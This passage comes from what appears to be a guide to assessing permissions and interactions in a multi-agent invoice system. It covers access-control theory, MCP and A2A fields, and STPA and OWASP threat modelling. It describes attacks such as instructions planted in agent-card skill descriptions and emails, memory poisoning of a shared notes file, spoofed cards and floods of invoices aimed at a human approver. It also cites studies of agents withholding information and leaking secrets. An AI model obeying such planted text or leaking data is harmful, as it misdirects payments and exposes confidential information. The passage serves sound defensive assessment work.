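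The theory behind such calculations dates from the 1970s, when a similar question arose for computers with many users. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell where it was not before.

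They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and the rights in the table record the symbols and the machine's state. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new row. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

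This result means only that someone can design a set of commands for which the question has no answer. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it as meaning that the question never has one. Harrison and colleagues stressed that an assessor might still settle the question for a particular system. They gave a general method only for systems in which each command makes a single change, and they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this case is.

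A year later, Lipton and Snyder (1977) published a more useful positive result in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, which studied what became known as the take-grant model. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out the model with four fixed rules. A party with a "take" link to another can take that party's rights, and a party with a "grant" link to another can pass its own rights to it. Any active party can create a new party or give up rights it has.

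If everyone in the system is an active party, one party can obtain a right over an object exactly when some party already has that right and a chain of take and grant links joins the two. The links can point in either direction, because two cooperating parties can pass rights both ways. Checking this means testing whether two points on a graph are connected, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

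Bishop calls a connected group of active parties an "island", in which any right that one member has is available to all the others. If the assessor treats every message route and shared file as a take or grant link, the four invoice agents form a single island. This agrees with the table above, and both results are upper limits because they assume that everyone cooperates.

Snyder also worked out how many parties must act for a right to spread, which he called the size of the "conspiracy". Applied loosely to the invoice system, this gives the number of agents a fraud depends on. The fraud that starts with the stranger's email depends on three agents acting: intake, records and payment. If the records and payment agents shared the finance-service login, intake and either one of them would be enough, because each could both change the account and pay it.

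The two models lead to such different answers mainly because Harrison and colleagues allowed any set of commands, while the take-grant model has four fixed ones. A company that wants a system that can be assessed should therefore use a small, fixed set of rules for passing on permissions.

### Agents that can create agents

The proof by Harrison and colleagues depends on creating new rows, which give the imitation machine more tape. Without commands that create anything, the question can always be decided, but they showed that deciding it can still be extremely hard, probably taking time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. A cap on the number of agents therefore makes an answer possible in principle, but not necessarily easy to find.

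Creation does not always make the question undecidable. The take-grant model allows unlimited creation, and the question can still be answered in linear time. Bishop describes another model in which the question stays decidable if a newly created party never has more rights than its creator and creation cannot run in a loop. For example, if a coordinator can start researchers, no researcher or descendant of a researcher may start a coordinator. In a paper listed in *The safety problem in access control*, Ravi Sandhu later proved that the question can become undecidable in that model if loops are possible.

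Both conditions are sensible requirements for agents that start other agents. The ban on loops is easy to check if the software has a fixed list of agent types and what each can start. The limit on rights is harder to confirm, given that South found no clear mechanism for narrowing authority along a chain.

When agents come in fixed types, the assessor can treat all copies of one type as a single component that holds every permission any copy could receive. The calculation then doesn't grow with the number of copies, although spending limits still have to cover all the copies together. Some software lets an agent write a new agent's specification and choose its tools and credentials. In that case, the assessor has to count everything the creating agent could hand out as part of that agent's own effective permissions.

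### Comparing the result with intended authority

The assessor can now take the calculated set to the principal and ask which entries the company meant to allow. For the intake agent, the company probably meant to allow reading invoices, looking up suppliers' web pages and passing details to the coordinator. It never intended the agent to be able to change bank details or pay a stranger. The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs of July 2026 are another case in which access was wider than intended authority.

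A permission can also match what the principal intended and still be dangerous at a particular moment. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) call this a mismatch between trust and authorisation. An agent with permission to read email may use that permission to summarise meeting notes or, after reading a malicious message, to find password-reset links. The message makes the agent much less trustworthy but leaves its permissions unchanged. They conclude that existing defences concentrate on what agents read and plan, and neglect the point at which the system grants permission. The survey gives three different figures for the number of works it covers (more than 200, 87 and 81), so its account of where defences concentrate is approximate.

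Shi, Du and colleagues also claim that fixed permissions cannot govern such agents at all, but their proof shows only that an agent's behaviour cannot always be predicted. The proof uses an agent instructed to run an arbitrary computation and to delete the system's files if the computation finishes. No algorithm can predict for every computation whether it will finish, so none can predict for every such agent whether it will try to delete the files. But if the agent's credentials do not allow deletion, and no other component would delete the files for it, the attempt will fail whether or not anyone predicted it.

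One proposal is to adjust permissions while the agent is running. The system multiplies trust in the agent's information by trust in its plan, then divides by the risk of the action. It allows the action if the ratio is high, refers it to a person if the ratio is middling, and blocks it if the ratio is low.

In an invented example, changing bank details has a risk of 0.6. A request from the finance manager scores 0.9 for the information and 0.9 for the plan, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.35. The same request from an unknown sender scores 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.45. If the system blocks anything below 1, it refuses the unknown sender's request and may accept the manager's. But this depends on accurate scores, and a forger who can make an email look as if it came from the manager would receive the manager's score.

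## What interoperability standards document and what they leave out

An interoperability standard is a shared specification that lets agents and tools from different makers connect. MCP connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it a task. Under both standards, the operator of a tool server or agent supplies a description in a fixed format, which an assessor can save and compare with the inventory. These descriptions contain what another program needs to connect, which is much less than a safety assessment requires.

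### How an agent finds a tool through MCP

Suppose the payment agent gets its payment tool from an MCP server that the company's finance department runs. A program called the client connects the agent to the server. Earlier versions of MCP began each connection with an opening exchange, but the version of 28 July 2026 removed it. According to *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request now carries the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports.

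The client sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools exist. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification on this step, sets out what the reply contains. For the payment tool, the main fields might look like this.

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Name | `submit_payment` |
| Description | Pays a supplier from the company's main account |
| Input schema | `account` (text), `amount_cents` (whole number), `reference` (text) |
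| Output schema (optional) | `payment_id` (text), `status` (text) |
| Annotations (optional) | Changes data; do not repeat automatically |

The name identifies a tool only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the servers' names may also clash, so the inventory should record each server's address. The description is free text, but the input schema is more exact, and a program can use it to reject a payment whose amount is not a whole number. The entry does not show whether a payment above $5,000 waits for the clerk's approval.

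The July version also made a saved tool list better evidence. A server's list may still change over time and vary with the caller's credentials, but it may no longer vary between connections. If the assessor and the payment agent request the list at the same moment with the same credentials, a compliant server must return the same list to both.

Because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer has sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, a short string such as a batch number, which the agent includes in later calls. If the payment agent writes the handle of an open payment batch in the notes file, the other three agents can read it. The MCP specification advises servers to check the caller's authorisation whenever a call includes a handle. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the assessor should search the notes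 file for handles as well as passwords.

### What the hints about a tool mean

The optional annotations include four hints about a tool's behaviour.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| Destructive | Its changes may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
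| Open-world | The tool deals with outside people, sites or systems | True |

The default values are deliberately cautious, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that could delete data. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledges in an article on these annotations that clients vary in how strictly they follow this rule. Most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it.

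Whoever writes an MCP server also writes the annotations on its tools, and the protocol cannot check them, so a tool marked as read-only can still delete files. During the design discussions, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The project decided to call the annotations hints, tell clients to distrust them by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

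How useful these hints are to an assessor depends on who wrote the server. If the finance department wrote it, the hints come from the company's own staff, and the assessor can check them against the code. If a stranger wrote it, a "read-only" hint does not justify skipping a test. The project recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Even accurate hints describe only one tool at a time. The project's article cites a warning from the programmer Simon Willison that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The intake and records agents together have all three capabilities, and the hints on their tools could all be correct without showing that the notes file connects the two agents. In March 2026 the project had five open proposals for new annotations or related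 features, including one for marking sensitive data. *Key Changes* lists none of them among July's additions.

### Getting permission to call a tool

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can comply fully and still accept calls from anyone who can reach it. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a procedure, based on OAuth, for servers that clients reach over the web:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with directions to an authorisation server, usually along with the scope that the request needs.
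2. The user approves the access, and the authorisation server issues a token.
3. The client attaches the token to every later request.
4. If a later call needs a wider scope, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client can then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one.

The last step allows an agent's permissions to grow while it is running. The records agent might start with permission only to read the supplier register. The first time it tries to edit an entry, its client requests permission to read and write. An assessor who copied the token's scopes on launch day would have recorded that the agent could not change bank details.

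A server's published list of scopes is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, and the server may later request scopes that are not on it. The list therefore may not show all the access a client could get. The assessor should ask whoever runs the authorisation server how much access it would ever give the client, and whether a person has to approve each increase.

A server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to other services, which limits how far authority can spread. The payment server would therefore reject a token issued for the supplier register. These requirements do not stop the records agent from giving its token to another agent, which could then use it at the register.

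The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It does not require this, so a company could truthfully claim that its payment agent complies with MCP even if nobody supervises the payments.

### How MCP announces changes

A server can notify clients when its list of tools changes, but only if the server offers this feature and the client subscribes to it. The notice does not identify the change, so the client must request the whole list again. Each list also specifies how long the client may keep using its saved copy. The specification's example is five minutes, and a client that relies on its saved copy could miss a change for that long. None of this helps with tools whose behavior changes while their listing stays the same, like those that Chen and colleagues recorded.

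The July version makes agents easier to monitor from outside. Requests sent over the web must now name the tool in a header, a label that other programs can read without opening the message. A company can route all its agents' traffic through a gateway that logs or blocks calls by tool name. The server's developer can also have the client copy chosen inputs into headers. If the payment server did this for `amount_cents`, the gateway could stop any payment above 500,000 cents that had no approval from the clerk. This control works only if the header matches the message, so the assessor should test what the server does when they differ.

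The MCP project plans to remove the protocol's logging feature after at least twelve months. It suggests OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording activity across several programs, as a replacement. OpenTelemetry can attach a shared reference to each request, so an assessor could match an entry in the agent's log with one in the server's.

### What an Agent Card contains

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Under A2A, an agent's operator publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of the agent, usually at a standard location on the operator's website.

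Suppose a company is considering letting its intake agent contact a supplier's billing agent, which answers questions about the supplier's invoices. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines fourteen fields for an agent's card and requires eight of them.

| Field | Status | Billing agent's entry | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description | Required | "Billing agent", "Answers questions about invoices" | Whether it can also change invoices |
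| Version | Required | 2.1.0 | Whether a new model or tool would change the number |
| Supported interfaces | Required | One web address, using A2A 1.0 | Which other services the agent uses |
| Capabilities | Required | Can stream progress reports | What work the agent can do, since this field covers protocol features |
| Default input modes, default output modes | Required | Text in, text or PDF out | What the agent keeps from the files it receives |
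| Skills | Required | "Invoice status", with a description and tags | How often the agent gets the answer right |
| Provider | Optional | The supplier's name and website | Who is responsible if another firm built the agent |
| Security schemes, security requirements | Optional | OAuth, with a scope for reading invoices | What the agent itself has permission to do |
| Signatures | Optional | One, from the supplier | Whether the card is true |
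| Documentation address, icon address | Optional | A help page and a logo | Whether the help page is current |

The security fields state what a caller must present to use the agent, but readers can easily mistake them for a description of the agent's own access. The billing agent could require a narrow scope from its callers while having an administrator's account for the supplier's whole accounting system.

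The skills listed on an agent's card don't limit what the agent can do. The specification defines skills as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at", and the supplier chooses which to include. For example, a billing agent may be able to issue refunds even if its card doesn't mention them.

Some agents offer an extended card to callers who log in. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which documents the protocol's data formats, shows that the extended card has the same fields as the public one. The extended card may list more skills, but neither card has a field for tools, the model or other agents.

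### Why callers cannot see an agent's tools

A2A's designers left these details out on purpose. One of the specification's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means agents can work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that a caller gets only a card, a task number and the states the task passes through.

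For example, the intake agent asks the billing agent whether invoice 1047 is still unpaid. The billing agent creates a task and reports when it has received, started and finished it. It returns the answer as an "artifact", A2A's name for the product of a task. The intake agent would receive the same messages whether the billing agent searched a database through MCP or passed the question to an agent at a third company.

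This arrangement lets the supplier keep its internal systems private and replace the model or reorganise its database without breaking its customers' software. Some operators disclose the omission. In its documentation, Storyteq warns developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model choice in its agents' cards, because a separate key controls access to tools.

Under A2A, an agent that lacks the authority it needs can pause a task and report that it requires a credential or a person's approval. If the caller is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. Ghumare advises sending any credential through a separate channel, since every agent in the chain could otherwise read it. Assessors can also look for these pauses in an agent's logs. If there are none over several months of varied work, the agent may have had more access than it needed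 from the start.

The standard allows extensions, so the company could ask its suppliers to list tools, sub-agents or test results on their cards. Callers that do not support the extension could not interpret these entries. The entries would also be the suppliers' own claims, which the company would have to verify separately.

### Registries and signed cards

A2A has no standard registry. Callers look for an agent card at the standard location, or in a catalogue their organisation has chosen or built. MCP has a public registry, but it does not store tool definitions. An assessor therefore cannot look up every component an agent might reach.

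A digital signature on a card lets the reader detect changes. The supplier's software puts the card's fields in a fixed order and removes stray spaces, so the same card always produces the same text. It then computes the signature from this text with a private key that only the supplier holds. The company's software formats the card in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card, even by one character of the web address.

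Ghumare describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where callers send their work. A signature prevents this only if the company requires one and already knows which key belongs to the supplier. Otherwise the attacker can remove the signature or sign the altered card with another key.

A valid signature confirms that the operator wrote the card, but it does not prevent another attack. The calling agent passes the card's text to its model, so a malicious operator can put instructions in a skill's description. For instance, the operator could instruct callers to include their full supplier list with every question.

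### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's parts. Companies use these lists to check, for example, whether their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can describe AI models. CycloneDX added this ability in 2023, with fields for a model's intended uses and test scores, and SPDX 3.0 followed in 2024 with profiles for AI software and datasets.

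Both formats can record some of the structure of a system whose agents act through tools, although neither was designed around such agents. In CycloneDX 1.6, the company could list the records agent as an application, its model as a machine-learning model, and the supplier register as a service. It could also state that the agent depends on the model and the register, and what type of data passes to the register. The format has no standard field for the agent's permission to edit bank details.

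SPDX 3.0 can document part of a delegation. It has an entry for a software agent, meaning a program with authority to act on a system, and a relationship showing that one agent has delegated an action to another. But it has no standard field for the permissions that went with the task. A bill of materials also usually describes a system at one point in time, so an assessor would look in the execution logs for the individual tasks a coordinating agent delegated.

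### How the standards compare with an assessor's needs

The table compares what an assessor needs with the fields that each standard provides.

| Assessor's need | MCP | A2A Agent Card | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Required | Absent | Optional | Optional |
| Permissions | Optional, as the scope that a call needs | Absent (the card covers only the caller's access) | Absent | Absent |
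| Data reached | Absent | Absent | Optional, for services | Optional, for training data |
| Side effects | Optional, as untrusted hints | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sub-agents | Absent | Absent | Optional, as ordinary components | Optional, as software agents |
| Version | Optional for the server, absent for each tool | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Test results | Absent | Absent | Optional, for models | Optional, for models |
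| Responsible owner | Absent | Optional, as the provider | Optional, as the supplier | Optional, as the supplier |

For the two bills of materials, "optional" means that the format has a place for the information, but a particular profile or contract may require it.

A company could use all four standards correctly and still leave the assessor without a record of what its agents are permitted to do. MCP scopes come closest to providing this, but they list the permissions a call requires, which may be much narrower than those the agent's account has. The assessor still has to get the actual permissions from each service's administrator. The test results are also of limited use, because a model's benchmark score does not show how the records agent handles a suspicious note about a supplier's bank account.

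### Different versions and different readings

The fields are comparable only if everyone uses them in the same way, and so far that hasn't happened. A2A 1.0 changed the card's layout from version 0.3, moving the agent's web address from its own field into a list of interfaces. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* still describes version 0.3 cards. Google Cloud documents the full 1.0 card for one product and the older layout for another. For a third, Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a "trimmed version" with only five fields, which omits the provider, the security requirements and the signatures.

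*ADR-0004* (2026), from the software project scitex-agent-container, records that an auditor's summary of A2A contained two incorrect field names. The developers found the errors by checking the protocol's own definition file. An assessor should also check field names against that file and note which version they used.

Two organisations can also use the same field name for different things. In A2A, "capabilities" covers protocol features such as streaming, while the documentation for Bernstein, a system that publishes A2A cards, uses it for broad abilities such as managing tasks. A program that compares capabilities across cards would compare unrelated information, and an assessor might take an empty field to mean an agent can do very little.

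Developers can also disagree about how to apply MCP's hints. The "destructive" hint separates changes that delete or overwrite from changes that only add. One developer might mark the payment tool as non-destructive because a payment adds a transaction to the bank's records and deletes nothing. Another might mark it as destructive because the money is gone. If a client asks for confirmation only when a tool is marked destructive, payments through the first developer's tool go through without confirmation. The MCP project acknowledges a similar difficulty with the "open-world" hint, since "external" can mean outside the company's network or outside a single computer.

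If a contract governs the connection, the company can use it to define terms such as "read-only". It could define a read-only tool as one that changes no stored record and sends no company data to anyone else. The intake agent's web-page tool would not meet that definition, because its requests can carry text out of the company.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on how to identify an agent and the person behind it. It released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), on 5 February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. In the paper, NIST asks what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should be fixed or last for only one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. The answers would affect,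 for example, whether people reading a log can distinguish between copies of the same agent.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would look at ways to trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. NIST intends to adapt existing identity standards for this. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also planned sessions to hear from the finance, health care and education sectors about obstacles to using agents. The concept paper sets no requirements, so an assessor can use its questions but cannot certify a system against it.

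### How widely companies use MCP and A2A

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agent products, found that 20 supported MCP. Only six supported A2A, and all six were platforms for businesses.

More recent figures suggest that MCP has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP clients and servers, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) puts the number at close to half a billion. These figures don't show how many agents use MCP, because automated systems often download the same package each time they rebuild a program. In the project's announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company, gives a measure of actual use, though at only one firm: agents now make nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries.

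Ghumare reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. "Support" could mean anything from a public endorsement to a product in daily use, so this number is hard to compare with the Index's six products. It is also compatible with Reid and colleagues' finding that firms rarely deliberately connect their agents to one another.

### Easier comparison and an open-ended set of components

The standards make some of an assessor's work much faster. Every MCP server replies in the same format, so comparing tool lists daily is practical. Without a standard, the assessor would have to rely on each vendor's manual, which might be out of date. The assessor can also collect agent cards from fifty suppliers and quickly find those with no provider or signature.

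The same standards make it easy to add components after the assessment. Suppose the company has 300 suppliers and lets the intake agent contact any supplier's agent that has a card at the standard location. If the number of suppliers with such an agent grows from ten in January to forty in June, the intake agent can reach thirty more agents, although nobody at the company has changed a setting. Calculating effective permissions requires a list of components, and in this case the suppliers determine how many agents are on it.

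The company can restore a fixed list of agents and servers by having the client refuse any that the company has not approved. Each entry on the list should include the address, the expected signing key for any agent card and the date of the last check. The assessor should also save a dated copy of every card and tool list with the results of any tests. If a supplier changes its card in July, the company can see that its May test applied to the earlier version.

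## What has to be examined in each interaction

Tool lists and agent cards describe one component at a time, but the fraud in the invoice system depends on what passes between components. The assessor therefore needs to list the interactions as well as the tools, and answer the same questions about each interaction.

### Listing the interactions

With n agents, each can affect n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) directed pairs, or 4 × 3 = 12 for four agents. Some harms need three or more agents, so the assessor also has to consider groups. Each agent is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. The empty group and the n groups with one member don't involve interaction, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1. Four agents form 16 − 4 − 1 = 11 groups: six pairs, four groups of three and one group of all four.

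The number of groups soon becomes too large to examine them all. Ten agents have 90 directed pairs and 1,013 groups, and twenty have 380 and 1,048,555. The assessor can examine every linked pair, but only those groups whose members could together cause a known harm. In the invoice system, paying an account of one's own choosing requires the permissions of the records and payment agents, and disclosing bank details requires those of the records and intake agents. Six of the 11 groups contain at least one of these pairs, so the assessor can set the other five aside until someone identifies another harm that agents could cause together.

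These formulas count only agents. A full list for the invoice system also includes tools, the notes file, the clerk and outsiders.

| Type of interaction | In the invoice system | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | Messages between the coordinator and each of the other three agents, in both directions | 6 |
| Agent to tool | Read the mailbox; fetch web pages; read the register; edit the register; submit payments | 5 |
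| Agent to shared store | Each of the four agents reads the notes file and writes to it | 8 |
| Agent to human approver | The payment agent's request and the clerk's answer | 2 |
| Agent to counterparty agent | Emails and web pages that a supplier's agent may have written | One per supplier |

That makes 21 entries before counting suppliers. The eight entries for the notes file combine into the 12 directed links counted earlier, because each agent can read what the other three write.

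### Deciding what to examine first

The assessor should start with interactions that could do serious harm the company cannot undo. An interaction's rating depends on the worst outcome it could lead to, so a note that anyone can delete still ranks high if the payment agent may act on it before anyone deletes it.

In the invoice system, anything that leads directly to a payment should be examined first, including the notes that the payment agent reads and the clerk's approvals. The intake agent's web requests are also near the top, because the company cannot recall data that has left. Edits to bank details come next if the company can delay payments to a changed account, but rank alongside payments if it cannot. Routine questions about an invoice's status can wait.

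Reid and colleagues suggest a similar order for allocating human review, in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, unusual or directed outside the organisation. The assessor leaves likelihood out of the order at this stage because nobody knows it before testing.

### The questions for each interaction

For each interaction, the assessor has to establish:

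- what passes, and in what format;
- on whose authority it passes;
- how the receiver checks it;
- what happens if it is wrong, late, malicious or missing;
- who would notice, and how soon;
- whether the company can undo the result.

The assessor has to trace the authority for each request back to a person. An instruction from the coordinator agent is not enough, because the coordinator may have been repeating text from an email. The assessor should also look for a way for the receiving agent to check the request outside the language model, such as a program that compares two account numbers.

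Missing information causes trouble because an agent may fill the gap with a guess. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence that omits the departure airport and the fare class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form with a field for each detail, the empty fields would have stopped the booking.

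The table applies the questions to one route through the notes file. The answers are hypothetical but follow from the system described so far.

| Question | Records agent to payment agent, through the notes file |
|---|---|
| What passes | Free text, such as "Invoice 1047 checked, pay $3,200 to account ending 4471" |
| On whose authority | Unknown, since the file does not record who wrote a note and all four agents can write one |
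| How the receiver checks it | It has no means to: the payment agent cannot read the register, and nobody built the account-name check |
| If wrong | Up to $5,000 per payment goes to the wrong account without human approval |
| If late | The payment misses its due date, or goes to an account that the supplier has closed |
| If malicious | Text from an outside email can become a payment instruction |
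| If missing | The invoice stays unpaid, or the payment agent uses an older note |
| Who would notice | The supplier, perhaps a month later |
| Whether the company can undo it | The note, yes; the payment, rarely |

The company could replace the note with a form that holds an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount. Conventional software between the payment agent and the bank would look up the account in the register. Reid and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement, in which agents handle only references and a trusted program inserts the real data after checking permissions. Agents could then no longer miscopy or invent an account number. But if someone had already altered the register, the software would pay the altered account, so assessors need to examine the route from the intake agent to the records agent separately.

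### Finding hazards with STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in complex engineered systems such as aircraft. It assumes that an accident can happen even if no component breaks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems.

Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Applied to the invoice system, they look like this:

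1. The assessor lists the losses to avoid, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. One loss is money paid to a fraudster. A related hazard is a register that contains an account the supplier never confirmed.
2. The assessor draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to each part, and what feedback comes back. The coordinator instructs the payment agent, the clerk approves or refuses large payments, and the bank returns a confirmation.
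3. For each instruction, the assessor considers four ways it could be unsafe. It could be absent when needed, or present when it should not be. It could also come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or not long enough.
4. The assessor works out what could cause each unsafe instruction, including false feedback, and writes a requirement to prevent it.

For the instruction "submit payment", step 3 might identify an overdue invoice, a payment to an unconfirmed account, a payment sent before the supplier has confirmed a change, and a batch that continues after a manager cancels it. Step 4 would show that the payment agent has no information about when an account last changed. The company could then require its payment software to hold any payment to an account that changed in the past five working days, until someone has phoned the supplier.

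STPA depends on the drawing in step 2. The notes file carries no official instructions, so an analyst who thought of it as storage would leave it out of the drawing and miss anything that could go wrong through it. Listing the links first, using Parisel's rule, reduces this risk.

The method is also hard to apply to language models, because the analyst has to describe the information on which each controller bases its instructions. For a thermostat, this is a temperature reading, but for the payment agent it is all the text in the model's input, which differs from run to run. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an analyst can use it to identify a dangerous delay but not to estimate how often the delay will occur.

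### Finding attacks with OWASP's guidance

Threat modelling asks how an attacker could misuse a system. OWASP, the organisation behind CycloneDX, published a guide for agents in February 2025 under the title *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. The first version lists 15 threats and sorts them under six questions. The assessor asks whether the agents:

- choose their own steps;
- rely on stored memory;
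- use tools;
- rely on logins to verify users or services;
- need people to take part;
- work with other agents.

Each "yes" answer adds a few threats to consider. The assessor then writes a scenario for each threat that applies and chooses from the countermeasures the guide suggests.

For the invoice system, the answer to all six questions is yes, so all 15 threats stay on the list. The list becomes useful when the assessor matches the threats to particular links. "Memory poisoning" applies to the notes file, where a false entry can remain for months. The threat of overwhelming human reviewers applies to the clerk. An attacker might send sixty plausible invoices on the last afternoon of the month and hide one altered account among them.

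Because the guide is a general catalogue, it cannot list the combinations that matter in one company, such as a route from a supplier's email to both the register and the bank. It covers false information that spreads from agent to agent, but many ordinary misunderstandings, such as two agents interpreting "due date" differently, match none of the threats it lists. The answers to the six questions may also be wrong. If the finance department regards the notes file as storage, someone may answer "no" to the question about memory and so remove the most important threat from the assessment.

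An assessor can use both methods on the same list of interactions. The five-day hold came from considering the timing of a payment, with no attacker in mind. However, an analyst who thinks only about control instructions might never consider sixty invoices arriving at once.

### How often handoffs go wrong

Neither method shows how often a link fails in practice. Researchers have measured this in test systems, mostly with models more than a year old.

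Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. Six human experts helped develop a list of 14 types of failure, and OpenAI's o1 model labelled all the records. About 32% of the labelled failures fell under "inter-agent misalignment", such as agents withholding information, drifting away from the task, or guessing when they should have asked for clarification.

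Reid and colleagues cite this result as roughly one in three failures, which is correct but easy to misread as one in three runs. If a system failed ten times in 1,000 runs, misalignment would account for about three failures, not 320. The category also includes more than handoffs. Agents whose actions did not match their own stated reasoning account for 13.2 percentage points, and an agent can make that mistake working alone. Without those cases, the share is about 19%. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B.

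*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a newer classification, but it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate either, because it covers only multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer. The same misunderstandings may be common in discussions that reach the right answer. Both classifications are more useful to an assessor as checklists than as estimates of how often failures occur.

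### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

A mistake matters more if later agents accept it. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured this with three agents in sequence. A planner proposed an answer, an executor saw that answer and worked on the question, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of three models on 673 multiple-choice questions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, which the paper calls 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 4 in others.

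The planner was wrong in 901 of 5,384 cases, or 16.7%. Its error rate ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on programming questions to 40.5% for GPT-4o on questions from standardised exams.

Reid and colleagues say the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the planner's errors. Barrak reports repair rates of 1.3% to 10.0%, depending on the model and role, but does not state what they are percentages of. The accuracy figures in the same paper imply about 690 wrong final answers. If they cover the same runs, the later agents reduced the number of errors by about 210, or 23%, which left more than three-quarters of the planner's total. If the repair rates were shares of the planner's errors, two stages with the highest reported rates could remove at most 15% of them. The rates are therefore probably shares of all cases, and the later agents were better at correcting errors than the rates suggest.

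Barrak also compared these pipelines with simpler ones that lacked a structured handoff, a consistent format that the software checks at each stage. The structured version was more accurate in 17 of 24 comparisons, slightly less accurate in five and equal in two. The largest gain was 36 percentage points, on programming questions, but the gains on logic questions were only a few points. This is reasonable evidence for using structured handoffs between agents, although a format check can confirm only that an amount is a number, not that the supplier is owed it.

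Barrak could also see every error because multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but the payment agent has no key to check a note against. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. The payment agent could likewise accept a note that says "bank details verified" without checking what supports it. The assessor should check whether the receiver gets the evidence, such as a record of the phone call to the supplier, along with the note.

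### Information that leaks between people

An agent that works for several people can give one person's information to another. Suppose the head of accounts payable asks the coordinator agent to arrange a confidential settlement with a former supplier. A junior clerk later asks it for a summary of the week's payments, and the settlement is in the same conversation history.

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, tested how single models handle a similar situation. They generated 20 meeting transcripts in which three people discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a surprise birthday party, before that person joins. They then asked each model to summarise the meeting for everyone while preserving privacy. Over ten runs per transcript, GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39% of summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. GPT-4 revealed it at least once for 80% of the transcripts,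 which is more relevant to an agent that does the same job every week.

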